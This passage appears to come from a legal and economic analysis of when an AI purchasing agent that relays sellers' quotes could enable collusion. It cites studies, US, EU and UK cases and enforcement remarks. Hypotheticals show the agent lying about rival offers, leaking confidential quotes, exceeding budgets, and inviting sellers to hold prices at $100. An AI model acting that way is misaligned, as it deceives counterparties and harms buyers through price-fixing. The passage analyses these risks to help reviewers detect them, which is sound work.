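With Lee's profits and δ at 0.9, q needs to be only about 13%. An agent that leaked a quote in one negotiation out of seven could therefore be enough to sustain collusion, provided the sellers recognised the leak and believed it. Cutting the agent's leak rate from 50% to 20% would greatly improve confidentiality, but on these numbers collusion could still work.

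### Published concrete prices in Denmark

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices individual producers actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had public list prices but gave large confidential discounts, and the authority hoped that builders would use the information to shop around. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the effects.

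The authority collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. Roughly once a quarter, it published each site's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices, usually about three months late. From January to October 1994, the average reported price rose by 19%. Consumer prices rose by 1.9% over the first three quarters of that year.

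The clearest evidence comes from four plants around the city of Aarhus, which had three owners between them and supplied nearly the whole local market. The authority released the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Between April and July, the four plants' prices rose by 20–25%, then stayed roughly level. Individual plants' prices at first differed from the average by up to 30%, but by the end of the data the gap was only 2–4% and the biggest discounts had disappeared.

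Albaek and colleagues looked for other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but it was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was over 50% higher than in 1994, producers used only about 41% of their capacity, so a capacity shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement got cheaper.

Prices rose much less in the other two regions. Only half of Copenhagen's plants were in the sample, so producers there learned less about their rivals. In Northern Jutland the plants were far apart and may already have faced little competition. This pattern fits the collusion explanation, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994, none from regions where prices weren't published, and no data on individual firms' costs.

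The authority stopped publishing in December 1996. It said actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen. Albaek and colleagues also cite research on American railways, where freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of individual contract terms.

In the Danish case, a three-month delay did not protect competition, so a platform can't assume that last quarter's quotes are harmless. Albaek and colleagues also explain why the producers' trade association had not already supplied the figures. Members who give secret discounts have a reason to misreport them, so competitors would not have trusted the numbers without costly checks. A platform's agent receives the real offers and doesn't have to rely on what sellers later say they charged. If sellers trust it not to bluff, it can give them price information they believe, as the Danish authority did.

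### Supermarket prices in Israel

Transparency had the opposite effect in Israeli supermarkets. After protests over the cost of living, parliament required supermarket chains, from May 2015, to publish online the price of every item in every store and to update any change within an hour. The heads of two chains, Shufersal and Victory, had warned that the rule could help chains coordinate their prices.

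Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, followed 69 products in 61 stores belonging to five chains. They had hired a survey firm to record prices before the rule took effect, and they compared the changes with those in four control groups:

- the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible
- 38 other products whose prices the Israeli Consumer Council already collected and publicised, often from the same stores
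- 28 products at a drugstore chain that was exempt from the rule
- 12 products in small grocery shops, which were also exempt

Prices in the supermarkets fell by 4–5% relative to the controls, mostly at the more expensive chains and in stores with weaker local competition. The design is stronger than the Danish one because a general change in food costs or demand would have affected at least some of the control groups too.

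Few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites, and Ater and Rigbi attribute the fall in prices largely to media coverage and advertising. Newspapers and broadcasters could now compare hundreds of products cheaply, and discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. A low price became a better way to attract customers because many more of them heard about it.

Price differences shrank in both countries, but prices rose in Denmark and fell in Israel. Similar prices across sellers are therefore poor evidence of collusion unless you also know whether the average price rose or fell, and why.

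The difference seems to be who learned something new. A supermarket could already send someone to read a rival's shelf prices, but shoppers could not easily compare hundreds of products. In Denmark, producers learned about discounts they could not have seen before, on identical products from a handful of sellers. Publishing retail prices does not always lower them, however. Ater and Rigbi cite a study by Fernando Luco which found that petrol prices in Chile rose after stations had to post them online.

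Telling A about B's confidential offer is much closer to the Danish case, because the chairs are identical, there are three sellers, and the discount was secret. The disclosure also doesn't help the platform's customers compare offers, since the agent already does this for them.

### What tips the balance

A reviewer can begin with six questions.

| Question | Favours lower prices | Favours higher prices |
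|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agent serve? | A buyer that pays the price | Sellers, or a platform that earns more when prices rise |
| Who sees the price? | Customers, or only the agent | Rival sellers |
| How soon do rivals see it? | Long after the order | Before they next quote |
| How many sellers compete? | Many | Few |
| How often do the same parties deal? | Once, or in rare large orders | In small, regular orders |
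| Is the offer binding? | Yes, and the buyer can accept it at once | No, and the seller can withdraw it if rivals don't follow |

Knowing whom the agent serves is less useful for predicting the effect on prices than it seems. The Danish authority wanted lower prices but probably caused higher ones. However, a buyer's agent has a reason to stop disclosing prices once the buyer notices that discounts are disappearing, while a platform paid a percentage of each sale has less reason to stop.

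The most important question is probably who sees the price. Public information often helps markets work, as Hovenkamp notes of posted commodity prices. Overgaard and Møllgaard say that competition would ideally have customers who know every price and existing sellers who know nothing about their rivals' prices. They doubted that anyone could arrange this, since price information that reaches customers usually reaches rivals too. A platform's agent could come close by collecting all the offers, choosing the cheapest and telling no seller what the others bid.

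Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. Suppose n sellers have equal costs and offer identical chairs, and a seller who undercuts the rest wins every order. Competitive profit is zero and each colluding seller gets 1/n of the total profit, so the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n. With δ at 0.9, three sellers can sustain collusion if they learn of a cut within three periods. Five sellers must learn of it within two periods, and ten within one. With eleven or more, collusion fails even if they learn of every cut within one period. In a crowded market, then, an agent may pass on a lot of information without much effect on prices.

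Regular orders help sellers collude because they can soon punish a rival's price cut. If the platform bought a year's supply of chairs in one contract, B could win the whole order with a single discount, and A could not respond until the following year. Overgaard and Møllgaard treat large, infrequent orders as having roughly the same effect as a long delay in detecting price cuts.

A seller can use a nonbinding offer to test its rivals' reaction without risking sales, so it matters whether an offer is binding. Overgaard and Møllgaard describe how American airlines did this through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a joint venture that circulated fares daily. An airline could announce the last day on which it would sell a discount fare. It ended the discount if the others followed, and otherwise moved or cancelled the date before losing any passengers. Over several rounds of announcements,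 the airlines raised cheap fares by $20 each way on hundreds of routes. The government's case ended in consent judgments that banned announcing these dates in advance.

B could do the same by telling the agent that it is "thinking of going to $95 next month". If the agent repeats this to A and A doesn't follow, B has lost nothing. If B made a binding offer of $95 instead, it would lose its orders for as long as A stayed lower.

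The effect on prices can also change over time. When the chair agent starts passing on offers, prices may well fall for a few weeks, because sellers are still quoting discounts they offered when they assumed their quotes were secret. Chair prices in those weeks would be a misleading test, and B's first quote each week would be a better one. If that quote climbs from $92 towards $100 over the following months while B's costs and customers' demand stay the same, B has probably learned that a discount no longer wins the order.

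## Looking for an agreement among the sellers

Price fixing, for which people in the US can go to prison, requires an agreement. If B's opening quote climbs from $92 to $100, customers pay the same whether the three sellers agreed to raise prices or each worked out alone that discounts had stopped winning orders. So a reviewer who has traced what the agent passes on still has to find out whether A, B and C have committed to anything with one another.

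### Why the rim decides the case

The platform's contracts with each seller are the spokes of a possible hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and they are easy to find. Lawyers call these contracts vertical because the parties are at different levels of the supply chain. They call an agreement among competitors, the rim, horizontal. In *In re Musical Instruments*, Judge Carlos Bea (2015) wrote that courts can judge the vertical and horizontal agreements in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy separately. Vertical contracts fall under the rule of reason, and horizontal price-fixing agreements fall under the per se rule. If there is no horizontal agreement, only the vertical contracts are left.

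Vertical contracts can still be unlawful, but the plaintiff has to prove that they harmed competition, which can be difficult and costly. As Bea noted, this gives plaintiffs a strong incentive to allege a rim.

The rim also matters to prosecutors. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, called it "the hinge" of these cases. In *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad says it makes no difference whether the hub is a language model or an ordinary spreadsheet, and that criminal charges are possible only if there is a rim between competitors; otherwise, the government has to rely on civil law.

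A court can infer an agreement among competitors (the "rim") from circumstantial evidence only if that evidence tends to exclude the possibility that they acted independently. The evidence does not have to rule out that possibility completely. Judge Diane Wood (2000) called such a requirement an absurd burden in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

### How US courts have found a rim, or failed to

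In six Texas cities in the 1930s, a company called Interstate Circuit ran nearly all the cinemas where new films opened. In July 1934 its manager wrote to the local managers of eight film distributors and named all eight as addressees in each letter. He wanted the distributors to impose two conditions on the cheaper cinemas that showed their best films later: charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket, and don't show the films in double features. Most of those cinemas charged 15 cents or less. With minor exceptions, the distributors imposed both conditions in the same four cities, and they all rejected a similar demand for the Rio Grande Valley.

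The government had no direct testimony that the distributors had agreed on this with one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. U. S.* (1939), Justice Harlan Stone, writing for the Supreme Court, inferred an agreement anyway. Each distributor could see from the letter that its rivals were considering the same proposal. Any that acted alone risked losing the business of the cheaper cinemas, but together they could expect higher profits. The conditions departed radically from how the industry worked, and the distributors accepted and rejected them in the same places. They also called only local managers as witnesses, not the senior executives who would have known about an agreement.

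Stone then went further and held that the government did not need to prove an agreement among the distributors. It was enough that they joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". On this reasoning, competitors can form a rim without communicating with each other, if each accepts an invitation that it knows the others have received. This part of the judgment is the most useful to anyone bringing a case against an AI hub.

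Three justices dissented. Justice Owen Roberts argued that a distributor who learned that its rivals had accepted found out only what it had to match to keep Interstate's business. In his view, each distributor had its own reason to please a powerful customer.

The same argument came up over toys. Toys "R" Us was selling about a fifth of all toys in the United States when warehouse clubs such as Costco began to undercut it. The clubs marked toys up by about 9%, compared with 30% at Toys "R" Us. In 1992 the retailer began pressing manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the same products it stocked, so that shoppers could not compare prices. The manufacturers were reluctant because the clubs were a growing outlet, and any manufacturer that pulled out alone might lose sales to its rivals.

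A Toys "R" Us executive testified that the company had carried the message "I'll stop if they stop" between manufacturers. Executives at Mattel and Hasbro confirmed that they had gone along because their competitors were doing so. The retailer then collected complaints about manufacturers that deviated from the arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found a horizontal agreement among at least seven manufacturers, and Wood upheld the finding. She thought the case was stronger than *Interstate Circuit* because it included direct evidence of communications. The FTC's order also barred Toys "R" Us from helping suppliers coordinate by passing one supplier's plans and intentions to another.

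The manufacturers had agreed on whom to supply, not on a price, but a price agreement can work the same way. Each seller's promise depends on the others' promises, and the hub passes assurances between them.

The FTC could have reached a different result. Wood accepted that some evidence supported the retailer, and she had to decide only whether the FTC's inference was permissible. FTC commissioner Orson Swindle objected in his partial dissent in *Toys "R" Us, Inc* that almost all the evidence of a horizontal agreement came from the retailer's executives. He also pointed out that many manufacturers could not survive without Toys "R" Us, which gave each of them a strong reason to give in on its own.

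Apple organised publishers in a similar way when it entered the e-book market. In late 2009, Amazon sold about 90% of e-books and charged $9.99 for new releases and bestsellers. Publishers feared this would drag down the price of printed books. Apple was about to launch the iPad and wanted a bookshop on it, so it offered the six largest publishers nearly identical contracts. Each publisher would set the price of its e-books up to a cap, keep 70%, and match any lower price another shop charged for a new release.

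For a new hardback with a list price of $25, Amazon paid the publisher about $12.50 for each e-book copy, even if it sold the copy for less. At Apple's cap of $12.99, the publisher would receive about $9.09. If Amazon kept charging $9.99, the matching clause would force Apple's price down to $9.99, and the publisher would get only $6.99. Signing with Apple therefore made sense only for a publisher that could also take control of Amazon's price, and publishers doubted that any of them could do so alone.

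Apple gave the publishers the assurance they needed. It said it would open the shop only if enough of them joined, and it kept telling them who had signed. Penguin agreed to join only if four others did. To win over HarperCollins, Apple's negotiator asked Steve Jobs to tell the head of its parent company that three publishers had signed, "so there is no leap of faith here". The publishers' chief executives also phoned one another 34 times in three days.

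In *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit upheld the finding that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among publishers. The average price of the five participating publishers' e-books rose by 23.9% in a year. Random House stayed out at first, and the prices of its new releases and bestsellers hardly changed in the five months after Apple's e-book shop opened. The dissenting judge accepted that Apple had organised the conspiracy but thought the per se rule should not apply to an organiser that did not compete with the publishers. The majority replied that the rule depends on the nature of the restraint, not on who joins in imposing it. Under that reasoning, the per se rule would apply to a platform that organised a price-fixing agreement among chair sellers, even if the platform made no chairs itself.

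Bea's case, decided two months later, lacked evidence of a rim. Guitar Center, which controlled nearly a third of US retail sales of musical instruments, pressed five guitar manufacturers to set minimum advertised prices, and each did. Customers sued, but they had no direct evidence that the manufacturers had agreed with one another. They relied instead on plus factors, and the court rejected all six.

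| Alleged plus factor | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| The manufacturers had a common motive | Every firm would like higher prices |
| They acted against their own interests | Guitar Center promised large orders in return |
| They adopted similar policies at the same time | They did so over several years, under pressure from the same customer |
| The FTC investigated their trade association | The FTC did not allege that they had agreed to adopt the policies |
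| They attended the association's meetings | Trade associations have many legitimate purposes |
| Prices rose while sales fell | The figures included cheap imports, and other causes could explain them |

Judge Harry Pregerson dissented because he thought the majority had dismissed the factors one at a time and that the factors together made an agreement plausible.

The court said it would have counted as evidence if a firm had made a move so dangerous to make alone that no reasonable firm would make it without an advance agreement. Raising a price is not usually that dangerous if the firm can quickly lower it again. B quotes every week, so if it tries $100 and the others don't follow, it loses a week's orders and goes back to $92. Small, regular orders make tacit collusion easier to sustain, and they also make it harder to prove a rim among the chair sellers.

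Interstate, Toys "R" Us and Guitar Center were all powerful customers, so market power does not explain why the guitar case came out differently. In the toy and e-book cases, witnesses and documents showed that whether one competitor agreed depended on whether the others did, and that the hub had told them about each other. Interstate's letter named every recipient, so each could see who else had been sent it. The guitar buyers had no such letter. They also lost before trial, after the court had let them see only a limited set of documents.

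An AI agent's message log could supply this kind of evidence. Glad expects software to leave more evidence than a conspiracy planned on paper, because every query and settings change leaves a record. But private plaintiffs usually have to survive a motion to dismiss before they can read a platform's logs, so they may lose because they don't yet have the messages that would prove their case.

### Concerted practices in Europe

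EU and UK law can reach conduct that would be hard to call an agreement in the United States, because a concerted practice is enough. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online booking system used by travel agencies in Lithuania. In August 2009 the system's operator, Eturas, sent a message through it announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings. Eturas then changed the software to reduce larger discounts to the cap automatically. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

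An agency could be at risk even if it never replied. The court held that if an agency knew the message's content, national judges could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had clearly objected, reported the message to the authorities, or systematically given discounts above the cap. But the fact that Eturas had sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. Judges needed other evidence, and the agency had to have a fair chance to answer it.

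In 2006, the English Court of Appeal decided joined appeals about replica football shirts and toys, in which suppliers had acted as go-betweens for competing retailers. The retailer Sports Soccer had been discounting shirts made by Umbro. It told Umbro that it would raise its prices if other retailers kept theirs up, and Umbro passed this on to JJB Sports, a rival retailer. In the toy case, Hasbro spoke separately to two retailers, Argos and Littlewoods, and made each confident that the other would charge Hasbro's recommended prices.

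The court set out three steps for finding a concerted practice in such cases:

1. One retailer tells the supplier its pricing plans, in circumstances that show it intends the supplier to influence the market by passing them to other retailers.
2. The supplier passes the plans to a second retailer, which can be taken to know why the first one disclosed them.
3. The second retailer uses the information in setting its own prices.

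All three businesses are then liable. The court doubted a broader version, which would have required only that the first retailer could foresee the disclosure. Retailers and suppliers have good reasons to discuss prices, and a supplier may repeat what it hears for its own purposes. The same is true of sellers and a platform's agent. B tells the agent its price because it wants to sell chairs, and if the agent tells A, that alone is weak evidence of what B intended.

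### When the hub is a language model

Glad gave the example of two competitors that each supply the same pricing model with nonpublic data and follow the prices it recommends. He would want to know what the model did with the data and what the firms understood about it. If each understood that its data would shape the recommendations the other received and relied on, that understanding is the starting point for the antitrust analysis and, "in the right record", may be enough to settle it. He accepts that the law requires a meeting of minds, but only between the competing firms, so the model does not need to have a mind.

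This is close to Stone's reasoning that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly taking part in a common plan. But the letter in *Interstate Circuit* was a request for a specific minimum price, whereas a firm that only shares data with a model has not accepted any price. In Glad's example, the firms also follow the recommendations, which goes much of the way toward showing that they accepted one. The chair agent recommends no price, so a prosecutor would need something else to show that the sellers accepted one.

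Glad also suggested that an ordinary AI service might become a hub. Most providers train their models on users' inputs by default and disclose this in their terms of service. He argued that if competing firms know this and enter confidential commercial data, the model could connect them. This argument seems much weaker. A seller that pastes its price list into a chatbot may know that the provider will train on it, but not know whether any rival uses the same chatbot to set prices or whether the chatbot will ever reveal anything from the list.

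Glad said that intent lies in "the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". It does not matter who wrote the code. Prosecutors must show that the conduct was intentional, but not that the defendant knew it was a crime. A lawyer's approval is no defence.

His answer works best for a person who knowingly uses software to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. It is less clear what happens when a seller sets up an agent simply to sell chairs and the agent accepts a rival's proposal to keep prices high. Agents sometimes exceed the budgets their users set, so this could happen without anyone wanting it. Glad raised the possibility that agents might coordinate but did not say how he would treat an accidental deal. The seller would presumably be in a worse position if someone had read the log and left the agent running.

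Glad would apply the per se rule where competitors have agreed to stop competing "through architecture, through information sharing, or through follow-the-algorithm understandings". He stressed that he was not making law or announcing a theory on which he would bring charges. One court let a per se claim against Yardi go ahead, but others dismissed the Cendyn and Caesars hotel cases, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim (an agreement among the competitors themselves).

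Not everyone accepts that the rim, the agreement among the sellers, should matter so much. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, the economic analyst Meher Sethi argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because similar prices are ambiguous evidence and because a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. The legal scholar Eric Posner made the second point at a conference in March 2026 (MLex, 2026). In Sethi's view, neither reason applies to pricing algorithms, because experts can test how an algorithm works and a court can ban the particular feature that keeps prices high. Designing or adopting such an algorithm would then count as a "tacit agreement", even if the competitors had promised one another nothing.

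The point about remedies is persuasive for the chair agent, because a court could order it to stop repeating confidential quotes without telling any seller what to charge. Proof is harder. Sethi relies on algorithms following predictable rules, but a language model can answer the same message in different ways. Repeated replay tests would help. The theory also has to overcome the Ninth Circuit's Cendyn decision, which the Supreme Court declined to review.

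### Why a data company is a strong hub but hard to convict

Members of a cartel have to settle on a price, notice when somebody undercuts it, and punish whoever does. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) argues that a company that collects competitors' data and recommends prices can do all three better than an ordinary supplier.

A pricing company can change its recommended prices with demand and vary them between groups of customers, which makes collusion more profitable. A manufacturer that coordinates retailers by printing a suggested price on the box cannot easily do either. The pricing company also receives its clients' actual prices, so it can see at once who has ignored a recommendation. Clients could send false data, but that would worsen the advice they are paying for. If a client undercuts the others, the company can threaten to withdraw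 its service.

A useful service can support a higher price. Suppose a tool raises each seller's profit by 10% just by predicting demand better. A seller that drops the tool to undercut its rivals also gives up that 10%. The tool's supplier can therefore recommend a larger markup before sellers stop using the tool. In Harrington's model, the markup is higher where demand varies more, because good predictions are worth more there. So a platform that shows its tool helps sellers has given an innocent reason for using it, but has not shown that the tool is harmless.

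The chair agent has some of these powers. It sees every offer that sellers make to the platform and can stop asking a seller for quotes. But it cannot see what B charges its other customers, so it would monitor B less effectively than a company that receives all of B's sales data. And if the platform pays for the chairs itself, it has no reason to punish a low price.

Harrington expects data companies to be harder to convict than other hubs. A court may well wonder why a toy manufacturer discusses retail prices with competing shops, but the same conversations look normal for a pricing company because its clients pay it to have them. He suggests that a plaintiff would need something like evidence that the company told each client its software would push prices above the competitive level, urged the client to follow the recommendations, and made clear that it was telling the others the same.

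Plaintiffs have tried to fill this gap with the plus factor of acting against self-interest. Customers who sued the data company Rouse Services argued that no equipment-rental company would share sensitive information through a common third party unless it knew its competitors had agreed to do the same. In the case against Yardi, renters similarly argued that landlords would hand over confidential data only if they were sure their rivals would not use it to gain a competitive advantage.

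Harrington rejects this. He accepts that clients share data with the company. But if the company sends back only recommended prices, the clients almost certainly don't share data with each other, because the training process is too complex for anyone to work out a rival's data from those prices. A hotel also has an independent reason to supply its data, since it can profit from better pricing even if no other hotel uses the tool. Harrington would put more weight on economic evidence, such as whether prices rise with the adoption rate.

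He seems right that sharing data is not enough by itself. But his point about clients not seeing each other's data holds only for a system that sends back only recommendations. The chair agent can repeat a rival's quote word for word, or reveal it by always bidding $1 less. His other point is even stronger for the chair agent than for a pricing company, since B cannot sell to the platform without telling it a price. Giving the agent a quote is therefore no evidence of a rim, even if the agent passes it on. It would be different if B gave the agent information it did not need to make a sale, such as its plans for January.

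### Three versions of the chair example

**The agent bluffs.** B has quoted $92. The agent tells A that it has an offer at $85, and A drops to $84. There is no rim, because A has promised B nothing and B doesn't know that the conversation took place. If the agent bluffs to all three sellers in the same week and they all cut their prices, they have acted alike because the same customer put pressure on each of them, as happened with the guitar manufacturers. The first step of the English test isn't met either, since B never meant the agent to tell anyone its plans, and A never learned them.

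A platform that takes a percentage of each sale might instead try to raise prices by falsely telling A that B has stopped discounting. A may then keep its price at $100, but it still has no agreement with B. The FTC might pursue the platform anyway, because the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition does not require an agreement.

**The sellers know that the agent passes on their quotes.** Suppose the platform's terms allow the agent to show any offer to the other sellers. A, B and C all accept the terms, and each knows that the others have. This resembles the letter that named all eight distributors. But those distributors were asked to impose a minimum price, while the platform asks the sellers only for offers. Each seller also has an obvious reason of its own to accept, because it wants the platform's business. If discounts then disappear, tacit collusion explains the prices at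 least as well as an agreement does. A US court would probably find no rim on these facts alone, though Glad's remarks suggest that the Justice Department would want to know more.

The sellers' messages to the agent could change that. Suppose B writes, "We won't go below $95 as long as nobody else does." This makes sense mainly as a message to A and C, because it does nothing to help B win the order. It is the same kind of conditional promise that Toys "R" Us carried between manufacturers. If the agent passes it on and A raises its price in response, all three steps of the English test are probably met, and a US plaintiff has direct evidence. A reviewer should therefore read the messages in both directions and look for statements from sellers that would be pointless unless a rival heard them.

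**The agent tells each seller that the others will hold at $100 if it does.** The platform earns a percentage of each sale, and its agent sends this message to all three sellers. The next week B raises its price from $92 to $100, and A and C also quote $100. Each seller knew that the others had received the same invitation, and each changed its price abruptly after getting it. The sellers didn't need to reply "agreed", because Stone held that competitors can accept an invitation by taking part. This is very likely a rim, and the per se rule would apply.

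The split of the orders could provide further evidence. With only a third of the orders, A gains nothing from holding its price at $100. If the agent starts giving A half the orders, A's average profit rises from $10 to $15 for each chair the platform buys. The chairs are identical and cost the same, so a reviewer should ask why the agent did this. The agent may have been giving A the extra orders so that A would keep its price at $100.

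If B gets the message and goes on quoting $92, it has not joined an agreement. In the EU, that would also help to rebut the presumption in *Eturas*, but B would be safer if it also objected to the platform in writing. A seller that says nothing and moves to $100 faces a serious risk of liability in both the US and the EU.

The platform's own liability is less certain if nobody there told the agent to send the message. Apple's executives, by contrast, knew what they were organising. On Glad's approach, the case against the platform's staff would depend on when they found out and what they did next. That would not protect the sellers, who read the invitation and acted on it. Even if the agent had made up its claim that the others would hold at $100, that would not help the sellers much. A and C might not have promised anything when the agent wrote to B, but the claim became true as each of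 them accepted.

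## Judging an exchange of price information when no price was agreed

The messages between the chair agent and the three sellers could raise an antitrust problem even if none of them contains a promise about prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, but competitors can violate it by agreeing only to share information. The Department of Justice explains that US courts generally judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. The plaintiff then has to prove less about the agreement than in a price-fixing case, but more about its effects.

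### What the American cases turned on

In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down an exchange run by an association of hardwood manufacturers. Members reported the price, buyer and other details of each sale, and the association circulated the reports, but nothing bound a member to any price. The committee behind this "Open Competition Plan", which the Court quoted, wanted manufacturers to rely on what competitors told them instead of the "frequently misleading and colored statements of the buyer". The reports let sellers check whether buyers were bluffing. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought the Sherman Act did not require rivals to compete blindly. The majority ruled against the plan because it concluded that the plan was meant to raise prices. The association's manager had urged members to hold back production.

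Four years later, an association of flooring manufacturers won. Its secretary also collected figures on sales and stocks, but he sent members only summaries that did not reveal whose figures they were. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States* (1925), nobody had alleged or proved an agreement on prices or production, and members sold at whatever price they chose. The association also published its statistics, so buyers could read them.

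In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), box manufacturers exchanged price information without an association or regular reports. When one wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked. The rival usually answered and expected the same in return. Justice William Douglas held that this expectation was enough to establish an agreement, even though the manufacturers had not agreed on a price.

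The 18 defendants shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States. Boxes built to the same specification were identical, and customers ordered only what they needed at the time, so lower prices did not increase total sales. A manufacturer that learned a rival's price usually matched it. Prices were falling throughout the period, but Douglas held that stabilizing them was still unlawful. For the same reason, a fall in the price of a chair from $100 to $89 would not show that the agent's exchange of prices was lawful if the price would otherwise have fallen further.

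Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with two others, noted that a newcomer could start making boxes for $50,000 to $75,000 and that the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. He thought the smaller and newer ones were as likely to cut prices as to go along with high ones. The formula for equal sellers who split the market partly supports him. With 18 sellers, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.944, even if everyone learns of a price cut within one period. This threshold is demanding if a period lasts a year, but not if it lasts a week.

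Justice Abe Fortas, who voted with the majority, relied on evidence of the exchange's actual effect on prices. In some instances, unusually sharp price cuts followed when defendants stopped exchanging prices. Fortas also wrote separately to say that the Court had not made such exchanges unlawful per se, although some of Douglas's sentences seemed to do so. The Court confirmed Fortas's reading in *Gypsum* (1978) and added, in a footnote quoted in *Information Collection and Dissemination*, that exchanges can sometimes make markets more competitive.

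In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), the Second Circuit turned these decisions into something close to a checklist. An Exxon employee alleged that fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had held down salaries by sharing what they paid. The court reinstated her claim (Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, 2026, *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage*). It found the allegations sufficient but did not decide whether they were true.

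Judge Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, looked first at the market. An exchange is more dangerous if a few firms dominate, their products are interchangeable, and customers buy about the same amount whatever the price. Jobs at different oil companies are not identical, but the companies had hired a consultant to match the jobs, which made the salaries comparable. She then looked at how current and specific the information was and whether the public could see it. The employees could not see the salary surveys, so they could not use them to ask for a raise.

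In the chair market, nearly every factor points to a high antitrust risk. Three sellers offer identical chairs, and the agent can pass on this week's quotes, which shoppers never see, along with the name of the seller who made them. The only unclear factor is how demand would respond to a higher price, since customers might put off buying chairs.

### What a buyer may tell a seller

The companies in all these cases shared information with their own competitors. But the chair agent works for a buyer, and US antitrust law has no general rule against telling one seller what another has offered. Two Supreme Court decisions from the late 1970s even treat the buyer as the proper source of such information.

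Both involved the Robinson-Patman Act, which limits when a seller can charge competing business customers different prices for the same goods. A seller can defend a special discount by showing that it tried in good faith to match a rival's offer. Plasterboard manufacturers said that they telephoned one another for this reason, to check whether a customer who claimed to have a better offer from a rival was telling the truth.

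The court of appeals would have allowed the calls as a last resort, if the seller had reason to doubt the customer and asked only about one price to one buyer, according to *The Robinson–Patman Act and the Supreme Court, 1978-85*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978), Chief Justice Warren Burger refused to make this exception. Good faith does not require certainty, he reasoned. A seller can ask the customer for documents, or consider whether the claimed offer is plausible given what it knows about the market. (The manufacturers still escaped their criminal convictions, partly because the trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider intent.)

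The following year the Court decided *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC*. The grocery chain A&P wanted milk for its shops around Chicago. Its usual supplier, Borden, offered a deal that would have saved A&P $410,000 a year. A&P then got a better offer from another dairy and told Borden that its own was nowhere near good enough, without revealing the rival's figure. Borden doubled the saving to $820,000, and A&P did not tell Borden that it knew this beat the other dairy's offer.

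The FTC held that A&P had knowingly accepted an unlawful discount. The Supreme Court disagreed, and Justice Potter Stewart's reasoning applies well beyond the milk market. If buyers had to tell a seller that its offer had already beaten the competition, he wrote, sellers would be less uncertain about one another's prices and would start to match prices instead of competing. So the law lets a buyer use a rival seller's offer to bargain without having to disclose it. Stewart's reasoning supports keeping a rival's price secret, as do the experiments in which showing sellers the best standing offer never lowered the price.

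Under this approach, the agent may tell A, "I have an offer at $85. Can you beat it?" Naming B is probably lawful too if the agent is only trying to get a cheaper chair. If the platform agreed to keep B's quote confidential, B may have a claim for breach of contract, but the breach alone does not violate antitrust law.

Bluffing can be risky even though an invented offer passes no real price between sellers. A&P had not lied, and the Court left open whether a buyer that did would be liable. In 1971 a court of appeals had held the grocery chain Kroger liable for obtaining a discriminatory discount by lying about rival bids. A platform that competes with other buyers of chairs could face the same claim under the Robinson-Patman Act if its agent invents an offer at $85.

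The law can be lenient when buyers pass on sellers' prices, partly because buyers want low prices and partly because sellers can't be sure they are telling the truth. The box manufacturers could often get a rival's price from their customers without objection, but they got into trouble for asking the rival, whose answer they could trust. A platform's agent may weaken both safeguards. If the platform takes a percentage of each sale, it earns more when chairs cost more. And if sellers know the agent never bluffs, "I have an offer at $85" gives A the same assurance that the plasterboard manufacturers wanted from their telephone calls. *Gypsum* and *A&P* did not involve such an intermediary, so they are weaker authority for a platform's agent than for an ordinary buyer.

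### When sellers bargain with one another through a shared system

The airlines that used the Airline Tariff Publishing Company to test planned fare increases on one another could also use it to bargain across routes. An airline might cut fares on a route that mattered to a rival and attach a code linking those fares to the rival's discounts on another route. The rival could infer that the first airline would end its discounts if the rival ended its own.

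The government sued eight airlines and the joint venture in December 1992. It alleged that the airlines had fixed prices and, separately, that the way they ran the fare system unreasonably restrained trade. The second claim is more useful here because it challenged the system's design. The last defendants settled in 1994. The settlement let them keep publishing fares that passengers could buy, but barred most advance announcements and the codes that linked fares on different routes.

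The airlines did not act for buyers, and their system did not have to negotiate with anyone. But the chair agent could serve the same purpose as that system if it forwards free text. Suppose A writes that it will "leave school orders alone if others leave offices alone" and the agent repeats this to B. No customer can use that message to buy a chair. The platform could prevent the problem by passing on only the terms of offers it can accept, such as price, quantity and delivery date.

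### The safety zones and what has replaced them

For years, companies that shared data could follow a rule of thumb. In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC described "safety zones" for the health-care industry, within which they would not normally challenge an exchange of prices or wages. Danks and colleagues list the conditions:

- a third party managed the exchange
- at least five firms supplied the data behind each figure, none of them accounting for more than 25% of it
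- the figures concealed what any one firm charged or paid
- the data were more than three months old

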